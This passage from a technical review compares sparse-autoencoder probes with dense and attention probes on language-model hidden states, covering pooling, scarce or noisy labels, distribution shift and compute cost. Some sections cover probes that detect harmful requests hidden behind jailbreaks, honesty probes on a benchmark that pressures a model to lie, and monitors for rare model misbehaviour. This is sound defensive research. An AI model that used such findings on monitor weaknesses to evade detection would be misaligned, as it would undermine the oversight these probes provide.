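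Adding the attention probe to the baselines eliminates six of the nine wins for pooled latents. The last row shows four wins rather than three because it includes one for last-token latents, which involve no pooling, on true-or-false questions about computer science.

### The averages behind the win rates

The average AUCs over the 46 datasets show how large the differences are.

| Probe | Average AUC |
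|---|---|
| Dense, last token | 0.934 |
| Dense, attention | 0.940 |
| Dense, tokens concatenated | 0.874 |
| SAE, last token | 0.919 |
| SAE, mean | 0.876 |
| SAE, maximum | 0.924 |

Pooled latents are 0.010 below the last-token dense probe on average, even though they beat it on nine datasets. Splitting the difference into a part for the latents and a part for pooling gives

0.924 − 0.934 = (0.924 − 0.940) + (0.940 − 0.934), or −0.010 = −0.016 + 0.006.

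The first bracket compares pooled latents with the attention probe. Its 95% interval, which assumes the datasets are independent, is about −0.025 to −0.006, so the attention probe's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same split is more revealing on the nine datasets where pooled latents beat the last-token dense probe. There the average gain is

0.035 = −0.008 + 0.043.

Replacing the last-token probe with an attention probe, both on hidden states, raised the score by 0.043. Replacing the attention probe with a maximum over SAE latents then lowered it by 0.008. The attention probe did better even though these nine datasets favour the SAE side, having been selected because it won on them.

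Pooling helped both representations by similar amounts. Moving from the last token to the maximum raised the average for SAE latents by 0.005, and moving from the last token to attention raised the average for hidden states by 0.006. Choosing the better of the two rules for each dataset with hindsight would raise the average by 0.015 for latents, to 0.934, and by 0.010 for hidden states, to 0.944. The last-token probe on hidden states already averaged 0.934.

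The attention probe beat the last-token dense probe by more than 0.005 on ten datasets and trailed it by more than 0.005 on another ten. It was better on average because its gains were larger, averaging 0.043 compared with 0.017 for its losses. The dense side therefore needs both probes, since replacing the last-token baseline with an attention probe would have given the SAE side some undeserved wins.

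The table also shows that a high L0 hardly matters after max pooling. Raising L0 from 68 to 408 clearly helped last-token latents, but it raised the average for max-pooled latents only from 0.922 to 0.924. This may be because a latent that a sparse SAE drops at the final token can still fire elsewhere in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite this table as evidence that max-pooling hidden states works poorly, but the table doesn't include that baseline. Both of its "max" columns are for latents. Its only pooled dense probes are the attention probe and one that reduces every token to 20 principal components and concatenates them. Concatenation does poorly, but for reasons that don't apply to max-pooling. It learns separate weights for each position, so it can't transfer what it learns about a word at position 5 to the same word at position 12, and a text of 1,024 tokens would need 20,480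 weights.

### Four datasets

Individual rows show how differently pooling can work out.

| Dataset | Dense, last | Dense, attention | SAE, last | SAE, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: happy or not | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.853 |
| New York places: in Manhattan or not | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.805 |
| Medical text: one disease class | 0.618 | 0.655 | 0.563 | 0.686 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.742 |

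On the happiness tweets, pooled SAE latents beat the last-token dense probe by 0.066. The attention probe on hidden states matches that gain to within 0.002, and at the last token, latents do worse than hidden states. The improvement came entirely from reading the whole tweet, but someone who compared only the pooled latents with the last-token dense probe would have credited it to the latents.

The texts in the Manhattan dataset are names such as "INWOOD BASKETBALL COURTS". Inwood is a Manhattan neighbourhood, but basketball courts could be anywhere, so the useful word often comes before the end. Both pooled probes improve on the last token, but the attention probe scores 0.067 higher than the pooled latents. One possible reason is that 128 latents can't cover all the neighbourhoods, streets and schools that identify a location, whereas the hidden states may share a direction for "Manhattan"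 across many names. If so, the gap should shrink with a much larger k. Adding learned weights on the latents might also shrink it, so a rerun would have to change k and the weights separately.

The disease class is the best remaining example for pooled latents, which lead the attention probe by 0.031. But the concatenated dense probe, which does badly almost everywhere else, scores 0.677 here, so a dense probe with a different pooling rule comes within 0.009 of the latents. All the scores are also low, and AUCs in that range are more affected by chance. The study's test sets have at least 100 texts. With only 100, each of these AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.05, and with 2,000 it would be nearer 0.01. The lead could be real, but one dataset with scores this low is weak evidence for pooled latents.

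MNLI contains pairs of sentences labeled by how they are related, for example whether the first implies the second. The relation isn't in any single word, so the model has to compare the sentences to determine it, and the result is most likely to be available near the end. Taking the maximum over latents mixes the concepts from both sentences and discards which sentence each came from, and the AUC falls from 0.807 to 0.742. The attention probe's AUC is only 0.012 below the last-token probe's. The attention probe has no position term, so it can concentrate on the end only if hidden states there differ from the others.

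The pattern is the same on another sentence-pair dataset, where the task is to detect paraphrases. The dense last-token probe scores 0.891, the attention probe 0.867 and the pooled-latent probe 0.777. The datasets where pooling helps most mainly involve properties that individual words reveal, such as emotion, hate speech or location. On these datasets, a last-token baseline is weakest and pooled latents are most likely to look good.

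### A neural baseline that read one token

Gallifant and colleagues got their positive results mainly on tasks of that kind. They tested jailbreak detection, harmful-prompt screening and toxicity detection in several languages, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. With latents summed over all tokens and binarised, their classifiers reached a macro F1 above 0.8. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The 9-billion-parameter models averaged above 0.85.

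The binarised latents beat both baselines, which were a probe on the last token's hidden state and TF-IDF. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

The TF-IDF baseline uses the whole text but no neural network, and the neural baseline uses only one token. The study tests neither a dense probe that pools over tokens nor a last-token probe on sparse autoencoder latents, so it measures only the combined effect of pooling and using latents. Pooling may matter here because a toxic message often contains one or two toxic words, and a last-token probe may do badly on such a message whether its input is hidden states or latents.

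The dense baseline and the latents may also come from different layers. Gallifant and colleagues describe the baseline as a last-token probe in one place and a final-layer probe in another. If it used only the final layer, the latents from the middle layers had a further advantage. However, the figure captions describe the baseline as the best hidden-state result on each task, averaged over the three models, which suggests it wasn't limited to the final layer. The study gives good evidence that summed latents can classify these texts well, but it doesn't show whether a mean-pooled or attention probe would have done worse, or by how much.

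### Three weak ways to pool hidden states

Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, came closer to a full comparison. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, they trained probes on a version of GPT-4o for four tasks:

- harassment and violence, two labels on the same 2,610 passages, which experts had labelled by hand
- hallucination, with 10,000 of the model's own answers to factual questions
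- sentiment, with about 10,000 film reviews

For the first three tasks, a probe on max-pooled SAE latents beat a last-token probe on hidden states. The SAE probe used 1,000 latents, but ten were already competitive for harassment, which had plenty of training data.

Tillman and Mossing tried more ways of pooling dense hidden states than Gallifant's study did. Taking an elementwise maximum did worse than using the last token. The table in Kantamneni's study lacks this evidence, and the result conflicts with Anthropic's on synthetic prompts, where the same rule helped. Scaling each token's hidden state to unit length and then averaging did substantially worse than using the last token. This result may not apply to an ordinary mean, which keeps the lengths.

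They did not train a dense probe with learned token weights or one that takes the maximum of token scores, though these rules are the best suited to finding a violent sentence in a long conversation. They mention the attention probes from Kantamneni's study as related work but don't include one in their comparison. They conclude that SAE probes outperform dense probes and advise using them when there is compute to train an SAE, but they tested SAE probes only against dense probes that use the last token or one of two poor pooling rules.

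There are also smaller reasons for caution. The paper reports curves but no table of values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps. The harassment test set has 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018. The paper describes training and test splits but no validation split, so the researchers may have chosen settings on the test data. That would help the SAE probe more than the dense probe, because the SAE probe has two settings to choose, the penalty and the number of latents, while the dense probe has only the penalty.

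Sentiment was the exception, with max-pooled latents doing worse than last-token probes when there were few labels. Switching to latents at the last token improved the result, and a last-token probe on the encoder's values before sparsification did about as well as the dense one. Tillman and Mossing conclude that the pooling caused the loss, rather than the latents. They could infer this because they had run the last-token SAE probe. The attention result involves the same kind of inference in the opposite direction.

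### Prompted probing

The same study also tested prompted probing, which asks the language model itself to bring the evidence to one place.

1. Put the text to be checked into a new prompt and add a question after it, such as whether the passage contains violence, to be answered with "Yes" or "No".
2. Run the language model on this prompt, stopping before it answers.
3. Train a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token.

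The probe reads a single token, but that token follows a question about the concept, so the model's attention layers probably gather the relevant evidence there, in effect doing the pooling. The method needs no SAE but requires extra computation for every text.

Prompted probing was the most data-efficient method in the study. It beat the ordinary last-token probe, especially when labels were scarce, and with plenty of labels it did about as well as max-pooled latents. Putting the question both before and after the text worked slightly better than putting it only after.

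Tillman and Mossing also compared it with using the model's answer, which they scored by how much it favoured "Yes" over "No". This method needs no training data and was hard to beat with few labels. With enough labels, probes could beat it, by a wide margin on hallucination. Asking a model about an answer it has invented is apparently an unreliable way to check that answer, even though the model's hidden states help to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

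Combining prompting with SAE probes added little. On harassment, max-pooled latents without the question roughly matched the best combination. Tillman and Mossing suggest that max-pooling and prompting may both gather evidence from many tokens, with prompting causing the model to gather it at the last one. If so, an attention probe might do the same with much less compute than an extra pass through the model.

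However, the prompt both moves the reading position to a standard place just before an answer and specifies which concept to detect. If the probe still improved with a question unrelated to the label, the position would explain part of the gain. Without that control, we can't attribute the whole gain over the last-token probe to pooling.

### Learned weights on latents

Laid side by side, the four studies have different gaps in the crossed design.

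| Study | Latents | Hidden states | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Last, maximum | Last, elementwise maximum | Learned weights on either input |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Sum | Last | Any pooled dense probe |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last, mean, maximum | Last, concatenated, attention | Learned weights on latents |
| Tillman and Mossing | Last, maximum | Last, elementwise maximum, scaled mean, prompted last | Learned weights on either input |

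None of the four studies trained an attention probe on latents, which limits both the negative result and the positive ones. Kantamneni's experiment shows that a dense probe can match most of the gains of max-pooled latents, which is enough for someone choosing a classifier. But it doesn't test whether hidden states would still be ahead if latents were also pooled with learned weights.

There is some reason to expect learned weights to help latents. Taking the maximum lowers their score by 0.065 on MNLI and raises it by 0.094 on the happiness tweets, so neither fixed rule suits both datasets. An attention probe on latents could in principle learn to weight the end of the text for MNLI and the emotional words for the tweets. But choosing the better fixed rule for each dataset in hindsight only brings latents to an average of 0.934, while the attention probe on hidden states averages 0.940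 without any such choice. This suggests that learned weights would have to beat both fixed rules on a good number of datasets for latents to catch up.

The missing run takes little compute for anyone who already has the latents. Selection needs only one value per latent and text, so it can still use the maximum over tokens. The attention probe then trains on the selected latents at every token, with both k = 128 and k = 1,024, so that a worse result can't simply be due to too few latents. Adding the hybrid, which computes its attention scores from the hidden states, would show whether latents are poor for finding the right token or for classifying it.

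In *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, the interpretability company Goodfire argues that recent evaluations may understate the practical value of SAE features because they mostly used clean labels and training data that resembled the test data. This objection to the choice of tasks also applies to the multi-token experiment, even though its pooling comparison is fairer. Its training and test texts come from the same source, which makes the extra flexibility of an attention probe least risky.

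## Comparing the methods when labels are few, skewed, noisy or shifted

With a thousand balanced and correct labels, there is little reason to expect an SAE probe to beat a dense probe. The SAE encoder loses some information, and the dense probe has enough data to find a good direction without the SAE's latents. Subhash and Josh expected this, but hoped SAE probes would do better when labels are scarce, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test texts differ from the training texts. A good dense probe can be hard to learn in these conditions, so the benefit of starting from meaningful latents might outweigh the lost information.

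### Why hard conditions should help latents

A simple model shows how a shortage of labels hurts a dense probe. Suppose the hidden states of each class scatter around their class mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d = 4,000 dimensions, and the two means are δ = 4 apart. A probe that knew the right direction would have an AUC of 0.998. A probe that estimates the direction by subtracting one class's training average from the other's picks up a little noise in every dimension. With n balanced training texts, its AUC is about

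Φ(δ² / √(2δ² + 8d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.65 for 20 texts, 0.80 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000. Real dense probes do better than this with few labels, because hidden states vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions and the penalty helps too.

A latent that already reads the right direction has an AUC of 0.998 however few labels there are, but we need labels to find it. If an SAE has 16,384 latents that each fire on a random half of all texts, about 16 of them will match the labels on 10 texts perfectly by chance. With 20 texts, the chance of even one perfect match is less than 2%. An SAE with a million latents would have about a thousand chance matches at 10 texts and about one at 20. So if a single latent matches the concept, a few dozen labels are enough to identify it.

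In the same model, skewed classes and wrong labels act like a smaller training set. A set with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives is equivalent to 4n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) balanced labels. Flipping a randomly chosen fraction f of the labels in a balanced set of n examples pulls the two class averages together, which is like reducing n to n(1 − 2f)².

| 1,000 training texts | Worth this many balanced, correct labels |
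|---|---|
| Balanced and correct | 1,000 |
| 5% positives | 190 |
| 25% of labels flipped | 250 |
| 40% of labels flipped | 40 |
| 50% of labels flipped | 0 |

Distribution shift is a different problem, because more labels from the same source don't fix it. The argument for using latents under shift is that they ignore irrelevant cues, such as the length of spam emails.

### Giving both probes the same labels

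Training both probes on the same texts matters most when there are few texts. With six labelled texts, the result depends heavily on which six they are. Repeating the experiment with several random draws, and training both probes on each draw, removes most of this chance variation from the difference between the probes.

"Skewed classes" can refer to two experiments with opposite effects. One keeps the total number of labels fixed and makes positives rarer, which reduces the information in the training set. For example, 50 positives and 950 negatives are much less informative than 500 of each. The other keeps the number of positives fixed and adds negatives, which increases the information. In the simple model, going from 5 of each class to 5 positives and 1,750 negatives is equivalent to going from 10 balanced labels to 20. A comparison should report both class counts, since the ratio alone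 doesn't show which experiment was run.

The probes should also handle the rare class in the same way. A common approach is to weight the loss so that both classes count equally in total. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive then counts 350 times as much as each negative. If only one probe is trained this way, the comparison partly measures the effect of the weighting.

Validation labels still count toward the budget, and when labels are few they can be a large part of it.

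The class ratio of the test set doesn't change the expected AUC, but it changes how precisely the test set measures it. For a true AUC of 0.85, a test set of 100 texts gives a standard error of about 0.04 if half the texts are positive and about 0.1 if only five are.

### Few, skewed and noisy labels on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of these conditions, using last-token probes on Gemma-2-9B. In ordinary conditions, as noted earlier, their quiver of arrows picked an SAE probe on only 14 of the datasets, with a slight loss on average. They then made the conditions harder in three ways:

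| Condition | Range | Labels in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 texts | Standard |
| Skewed classes | 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positives | Same ratio as in training |
| Wrong labels | 11 levels, from none to 50% flipped | Correct |

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any training set size, class ratio or noise level. The quiver selected them on up to 40 datasets in each of the hard conditions, and more often when the classes were very skewed, but selecting them didn't improve results on the test data overall. Without the quiver, logistic regression on hidden states also had a higher average AUC than SAE probes in every condition.

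The result for very few labels is weaker than it looks, because the tie-breaking rule determined most choices and favoured k = 128 even with a dozen training texts. In theory, SAE probes have an advantage at that size because they have few weights to fit, so k = 1 or k = 16 would have tested this better.

For wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues did not use the quiver, because the flipped labels are in the validation data as well. With balanced classes and random flips, a probe with a true AUC of A has an expected validation AUC of

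0.5 + (1 − 2f)(A − 0.5).

When validation labels are noisy, the better probe still scores higher on average, but by less. With 40% of the labels flipped, a true gap of 0.02 shrinks to 0.004, which is too small to detect with a validation set of 200 texts. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that a practitioner would then use whatever had worked best elsewhere, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the narrowest SAE.

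The SAE probe still had the higher test AUC on many individual datasets, but its share of wins changed little with the noise level. If latents protected against wrong labels, that share should have grown as the noise increased. Kantamneni and colleagues observe that the SAE probe performs worse under heavier noise.

They repeated the ordinary, scarce, skewed and noisy conditions on Llama-3.1-8B with its low-L0 SAE, and SAE probes again did not improve results on average. On a few datasets, SAE probes had a larger advantage than on any dataset with Gemma.

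### One to ten positive examples

Someone who monitors a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and three harmful ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, first presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop) studies this case by comparing balanced training with training on the same positives and many extra negatives.

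The spam probes were trained on emails, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and tested on other emails and on text messages. The honesty probes were trained on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Both tasks used only texts for which the model appeared able to give the right answer. This separates the probe's errors from the model's, but it probably makes the tasks easier than they would be in use.

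The study covers 13 probes. One is an attention probe, and the other twelve are linear dense probes, SAE probes and cosine probes, each used with the mean, maximum, last token or a softmax-weighted average. A cosine probe checks whether a text's pooled hidden state points more toward the average positive or the average negative. The table gives the change from adding negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC with 1 to 10 positives. Recall is again measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

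| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The imbalanced training sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for MASK. Extra negatives clearly help with ten or fewer positives when the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. With 50 or more positives, most of the AUC gain disappears. On text messages, the benefit is doubtful even with few positives, and recall falls. One explanation is that the 1,750 spam negatives teach the probe a lot about ordinary emails, which is less useful for recognising ordinary text messages.

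Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the five best probes, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples. Tripling was best on average across all 13 probes. Performance fell at 10 or 20 times the original number, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. SAE probes kept improving, however, while cosine probes got much worse. This is one of the study's few hints that latents have an advantage, but the SAE probes also had 1,024 weights to fit, so they may just have needed more examples.

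The study doesn't clearly rank dense, attention and SAE probes. It plots individual probes' scores as curves, but its written results compare training sets, not representations. Attention probes had lower AUCs than other probes when trained with many negatives, but often had high recall when trained on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the many negatives overwhelm attention probes. The cause may instead be the loss, because the paper describes class weighting only for the linear dense and SAE probes. Rerunning the attention probes with the same weighting would show whether their learned token weights make them sensitive to skewed data.

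The choice of k is again a problem for the hypothesis. With one positive email, the selection step compares that email's latents with the average of the negatives, so keeping 1,024 latents includes many that reflect the email's sender, topic or layout. A large k may not suit a single positive, even though it worked best in earlier experiments with plentiful labels.

### Eight shifted test sets

For distribution shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on 300 changed texts for each of eight datasets:

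- For grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed as extreme versions of the originals.
- For three datasets about whether a text contains a phrase ("living room", "social security" or "control group"), they changed the language.
- For three datasets about historical figures (whether the person is male, American or a politician), they altered the names or used cartoon characters.

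They again compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, since validation texts from the original source can't show which probe will survive the change.

Logistic regression generalised better overall. However, the SAE in this test had an L0 of only 114, lower than in the other Gemma experiments, because Kantamneni and colleagues wanted one whose latents have descriptions on Neuronpedia. The test also used only eight datasets, and with 300 test texts an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.025. The experiment doesn't support the idea that latents generalise better, but it also doesn't show how much worse they are.

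### The living-room latent

In one of the eight datasets, the task is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One latent, described as firing on mentions of living rooms or parlours, had a test AUC of 0.99 on its own, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French.

To find out why, they had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent on each version. It was most active on the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one. The latent detects an English expression, not the concept its description suggested, and English test data could not have shown this.

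They had also considered whether the SAE probe did poorly under shift because it relied on irrelevant latents that happened to correlate with the label in training. They took the eight latents with the largest difference in class means, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them, and had OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance to the task, without giving it the AUCs.

| Rank by o1 | The latent's description, shortened | AUC, English | AUC, French |
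|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Settings, especially indoors, and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Places within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions, especially in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms about computers and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
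| 8 | Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Among the first seven latents, o1's relevance ranking has a rank correlation of 0.75 with French AUC. But the latent that o1 ranked least relevant had the highest French AUC, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.17. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that either the latent's description is poor or the latent responds to a quirk in the French test set.

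Keeping only the top-ranked latent, instead of all eight, raised the AUC by 0.024 on the French dataset and by 0.052 on the shifted entailment dataset. It failed on the politician dataset, where it apparently lowered the AUC by 0.077. (The paper prints this change as an increase in its main text, but concludes that the task needs all eight latents and lists it as a failure in the appendix.) Even where pruning worked, the gain was small compared with the loss from the shift. For living rooms, the best latent still lost 0.35. Most of the loss therefore came from a relevant latent that was too narrow.

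This weakens the argument that sparse probes generalise by leaving out irrelevant information. They can also leave out information that would serve as a backup. A dense probe can combine the English phrase with anything else in the hidden state that relates to living rooms, and some of that may carry over to French.

### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAE probes on the more practical problem of detecting harmful intent in user prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a request harmful even if it came with a successful jailbreak, which is text added to a harmful request to get a model to comply. They also rewrote some harmful-looking requests as harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request, so that a probe couldn't rely on alarming vocabulary alone.

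| | Training texts | Shifted test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Harmless prompts that models often refuse, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

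Smith and colleagues used 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 shifted test examples. They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. They therefore thought a sparse probe might do better than a dense one on the shifted texts.

The results were the opposite. A linear dense probe was nearly perfect, including on the shifted texts. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training set well. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe fitted the training set and did well on new texts from the same source, but did clearly worse on the shifted ones. Choosing the latents by the difference in class means or by an L1 regression gave similar results, so the selection rule probably doesn't explain the SAE probes' weaker performance.

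The choice of pooling method made little difference either. Max pooling over tokens was generally best, but using only the marker at the end of the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model already gathers information about harmfulness at that marker, which would explain why Anthropic gained more from max pooling on its biology task.

This is stronger evidence against SAE probes under shift than the eight datasets above, because the test set is large and the SAE had fine-tuning on chat data. But the dense probe's near-perfect score means that an SAE probe could at best have tied. The experiment shows that latents lost something that mattered for this task. It can't show what would happen where a dense probe itself fails under shift, which is the situation in which people want an alternative. (Sam Marks objects that even a perfect SAE might not have won.)

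### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

A dense probe failed under distribution shift in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, and SAE probes did better. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. For privacy reasons, the probes had to train entirely on synthetic messages but work on real ones.

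Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using English and Japanese text. It compared SAE probes with dense probes and with attention probes on both hidden states and latents. The main measure was recall, the share of names, addresses and so on that a probe found. SAE probes had the highest recall, and their lead over dense probes was especially large on real messages. The attention probes did better than the simple dense probe but worse than the SAE probe, even after extensive tuning.

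Goodfire's study tests the condition that DeepMind's couldn't, and it trains an attention probe on latents, which the pooling studies did not try. Its results are still hard to apply to classifying whole texts, because Goodfire labels every token. A passage of 128 tokens comes with 128 labels, so the probe doesn't have to locate the evidence, and pooling, which accounts for much of the difference on whole texts, is hardly involved.

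The choice of classifier also complicates the comparison. Goodfire used a random forest for latents and XGBoost for hidden states because each worked best on its input. It also reported results for a random forest on hidden states. Both methods build decision trees, which usually split on one input at a time. This suits latents better than hidden states, for the same reason that the elementwise maximum does. Goodfire also tried logistic regression. If it chose classifiers by their results on synthetic messages, it may have rejected a linear probe on hidden states that would have transferred better to real messages.

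Goodfire also mislabeled up to 50% of the labels, and SAE probes generally did better than dense probes at all noise levels. This noise is milder than that in Kantamneni's experiments because it only swaps one type of personal data for another, such as a name for an address. The labels still correctly show which tokens are personal data.

Goodfire offers several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones: a larger shift, a narrower SAE, labels on individual tokens, and Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The language explanation has some support, because on data like the training data, SAE probes beat dense probes in Japanese and in the mixed set but not in English alone. But the Japanese comparison used a different version of the model and a wider SAE, so language isn't the only thing that changed.

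Training on synthetic texts doesn't explain the result by itself, because McKenzie and colleagues also trained dense probes on such texts, and those probes generalised robustly to real conversations. But their probes classified whole conversations, and the size of the shift may also differ.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in a positive result, and it publishes the recall comparison as plots without a table. But its post also reports that DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover the exact words and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Rakuten still deployed the SAE probes. The case is a reason to test SAE latents for whole-text classification when a dense probe does badly on real data, particularly if the texts are in a language that the model handles less well.

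## Counting compute and unlabelled data

Goodfire estimates that its probes for Rakuten cost 10 to 500 times less than language models that get the same task as a prompt and do it about as well. The saving comes from reading the hidden states of a small model, so it applies to dense probes as much as to SAE probes. To see what the SAE itself adds to the bill, we can split the cost of one task into four parts:

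cost per task = A/n + E + F + N·r

- A is the cost of training the SAE, shared between n tasks. For a dense probe, A = 0.
- E is the cost of extracting and storing hidden states for the labelled texts.
- F is the cost of fitting the probe.
- N·r is the cost of running the probe on N tokens, at r per token.

The examples below use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. According to Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), the model has d = 3,584, 42 layers, 8.32 billion non-embedding parameters and 0.92 billion embedding parameters. The unit of compute is the multiply-add, one multiplication plus one addition. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiply-add per matrix entry, so a full forward pass takes about 9.2 billion per token. This excludes the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add about 2% for a text of 1,024 tokens.

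### Running the probe

| Per token | Multiply-adds | Share of Gemma's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 3,584 | 0.00004% |
| Attention probe, one head | 7,168 | 0.00008% |
| SAE probe, only its own 128 latents | 459,000 | 0.005% |
| All latents, width 16,384 | 59 million | 0.6% |
| All latents, width 131,072 | 470 million | 5% |
| All latents, width 1,048,576 | 3.8 billion | 41% |

If a service already runs Gemma to answer its users, the hidden states are already computed and the probe adds only the compute listed in the table. If Gemma runs only for the probe, it can stop after layer 20. The SAE suite numbers layers from zero, so stopping there means running half the model, or 4.2 billion multiply-adds per token. Encoding a million latents nearly doubles that compute.

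The table's figures are also for a probe that reads every token. A last-token SAE probe encodes one hidden state per text, so even the widest SAE adds only 0.04% to the compute of a full forward pass over 1,024 tokens. Pooling over all tokens multiplies the encoding compute by the number of tokens in the text.

The probe can avoid most of that computation if each latent's activation can be computed without the others, as in a JumpReLU or ReLU SAE. Once training has selected 128 latents, the deployed probe can compute only those, which takes 128 × 3,584 = 458,752 multiply-adds per token, whatever the width of the SAE.

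TopK rules out this shortcut, because the probe has to compute and rank all the latents even if it reads only 128. Tillman and Mossing used a fixed threshold instead, so their probe on 1,000 latents needs about 0.2% of the encoder rows.

Goodfire, by contrast, ranked latents across the whole sequence, although its type of SAE usually runs with fixed thresholds. Running the full encoder this way takes about 134 million multiply-adds per token for its 32,768 latents, which is under 2% of a forward pass through its 8-billion-parameter model. The full encoder therefore adds little compute for a narrow SAE, but it adds a lot for a very wide one.

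Learned probes can also take a lot of compute. The self-attention probe that Meyoyan and Del Corro tested has up to 35 million weights, which makes it closer in size to a full narrow SAE than to a linear probe. They argue that it matters more whether a method needs another call to a language model, as a separate safety classifier does.

Prompted probing needs an extra forward pass because it puts the text into a new prompt with a question. Suppose ten monitors each check a 1,000-token text with a 40-token question. If the question comes before and after the text, each monitor needs its own pass, for more than 10,000 tokens in total. If the question comes only at the end, Tillman and Mossing point out that all the monitors can share the pass over the text, which reduces the total to 1,400 tokens. Processing each of those tokens still takes thousands of times more compute than running a 128-latent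 probe.

### A network with a frozen first layer

An SAE probe with k latents is a small neural network. At a single token, its score is

s = Σ over selected i of u_i · f_i(e_i·x + c_i) + b,

where e_i is latent i's encoder row, c_i is a constant and f_i is the latent's firing rule. This is a network with one hidden layer of k units. SAE training sets the first layer, and the labels decide only which units to keep and what the output weights u_i and b should be. With max pooling, each unit takes its highest value over the tokens before the output weights apply.

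With k = 128, we fit 129 of the SAE probe's parameters to the labels. A network of the same shape trained from scratch has 459,009 parameters fitted to the labels and takes the same compute to run, so it is a natural baseline for an SAE probe. Kantamneni and colleagues included a small neural network among their last-token baselines, but none of the four pooling studies trained one whose units pool over all tokens.

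Varying the first layer shows where a gain comes from:

| First layer | What the labels fit | What a comparison with the SAE probe tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows, frozen, best 128 of 16,384 | Choice of units, output weights | Whether SAE training matters, or any large pool of non-linear units would do |
| SAE rows, then trained further | Everything | Whether the latents are better as a starting point than as a fixed input |
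| Random rows, trained | Everything | Whether the labels alone can find an equally good first layer |

The trained network would use an ordinary ReLU, because a hard threshold is awkward to train. It should also use the same pooling rule as the SAE probe. It will probably overfit with 50 labels but may well match the SAE probe with a thousand. If it matched the SAE probe only when labels were plentiful, the SAE's benefit would be to reduce the number of labels needed, as its supporters originally claimed.

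The same compute could go to an attention probe instead. Each head takes 7,168 multiply-adds per token, so 64 heads take exactly as many as 128 latents. Nobody needs 64 heads, but comparing 128 latents with a one-head probe gives the SAE side 64 times as much compute at run time. Both amounts are tiny next to the compute the language model uses, so the difference matters mainly to someone who runs hundreds of probes at once.

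### Extracting, storing and fitting

Running Gemma up to layer 20 on 1,024 labelled texts of 1,024 tokens each takes 4.4 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds. Every probe in the comparison can share this pass, since they all start from the same hidden states.

Storage differs much more between methods. At two bytes per number, the sizes are:

| What is stored | Size |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at the last token, or their mean | 7.3 MB |
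| Hidden states at all tokens | 7.5 GB |
| All latents at all tokens, non-zero entries only, L0 of 408 | 1.7 GB |
| 128 selected latents at all tokens | 0.27 GB |
| Maximum of each of 16,384 latents | 34 MB |

(The non-zero entries take four bytes each, because every value needs an index to say which latent it belongs to.)

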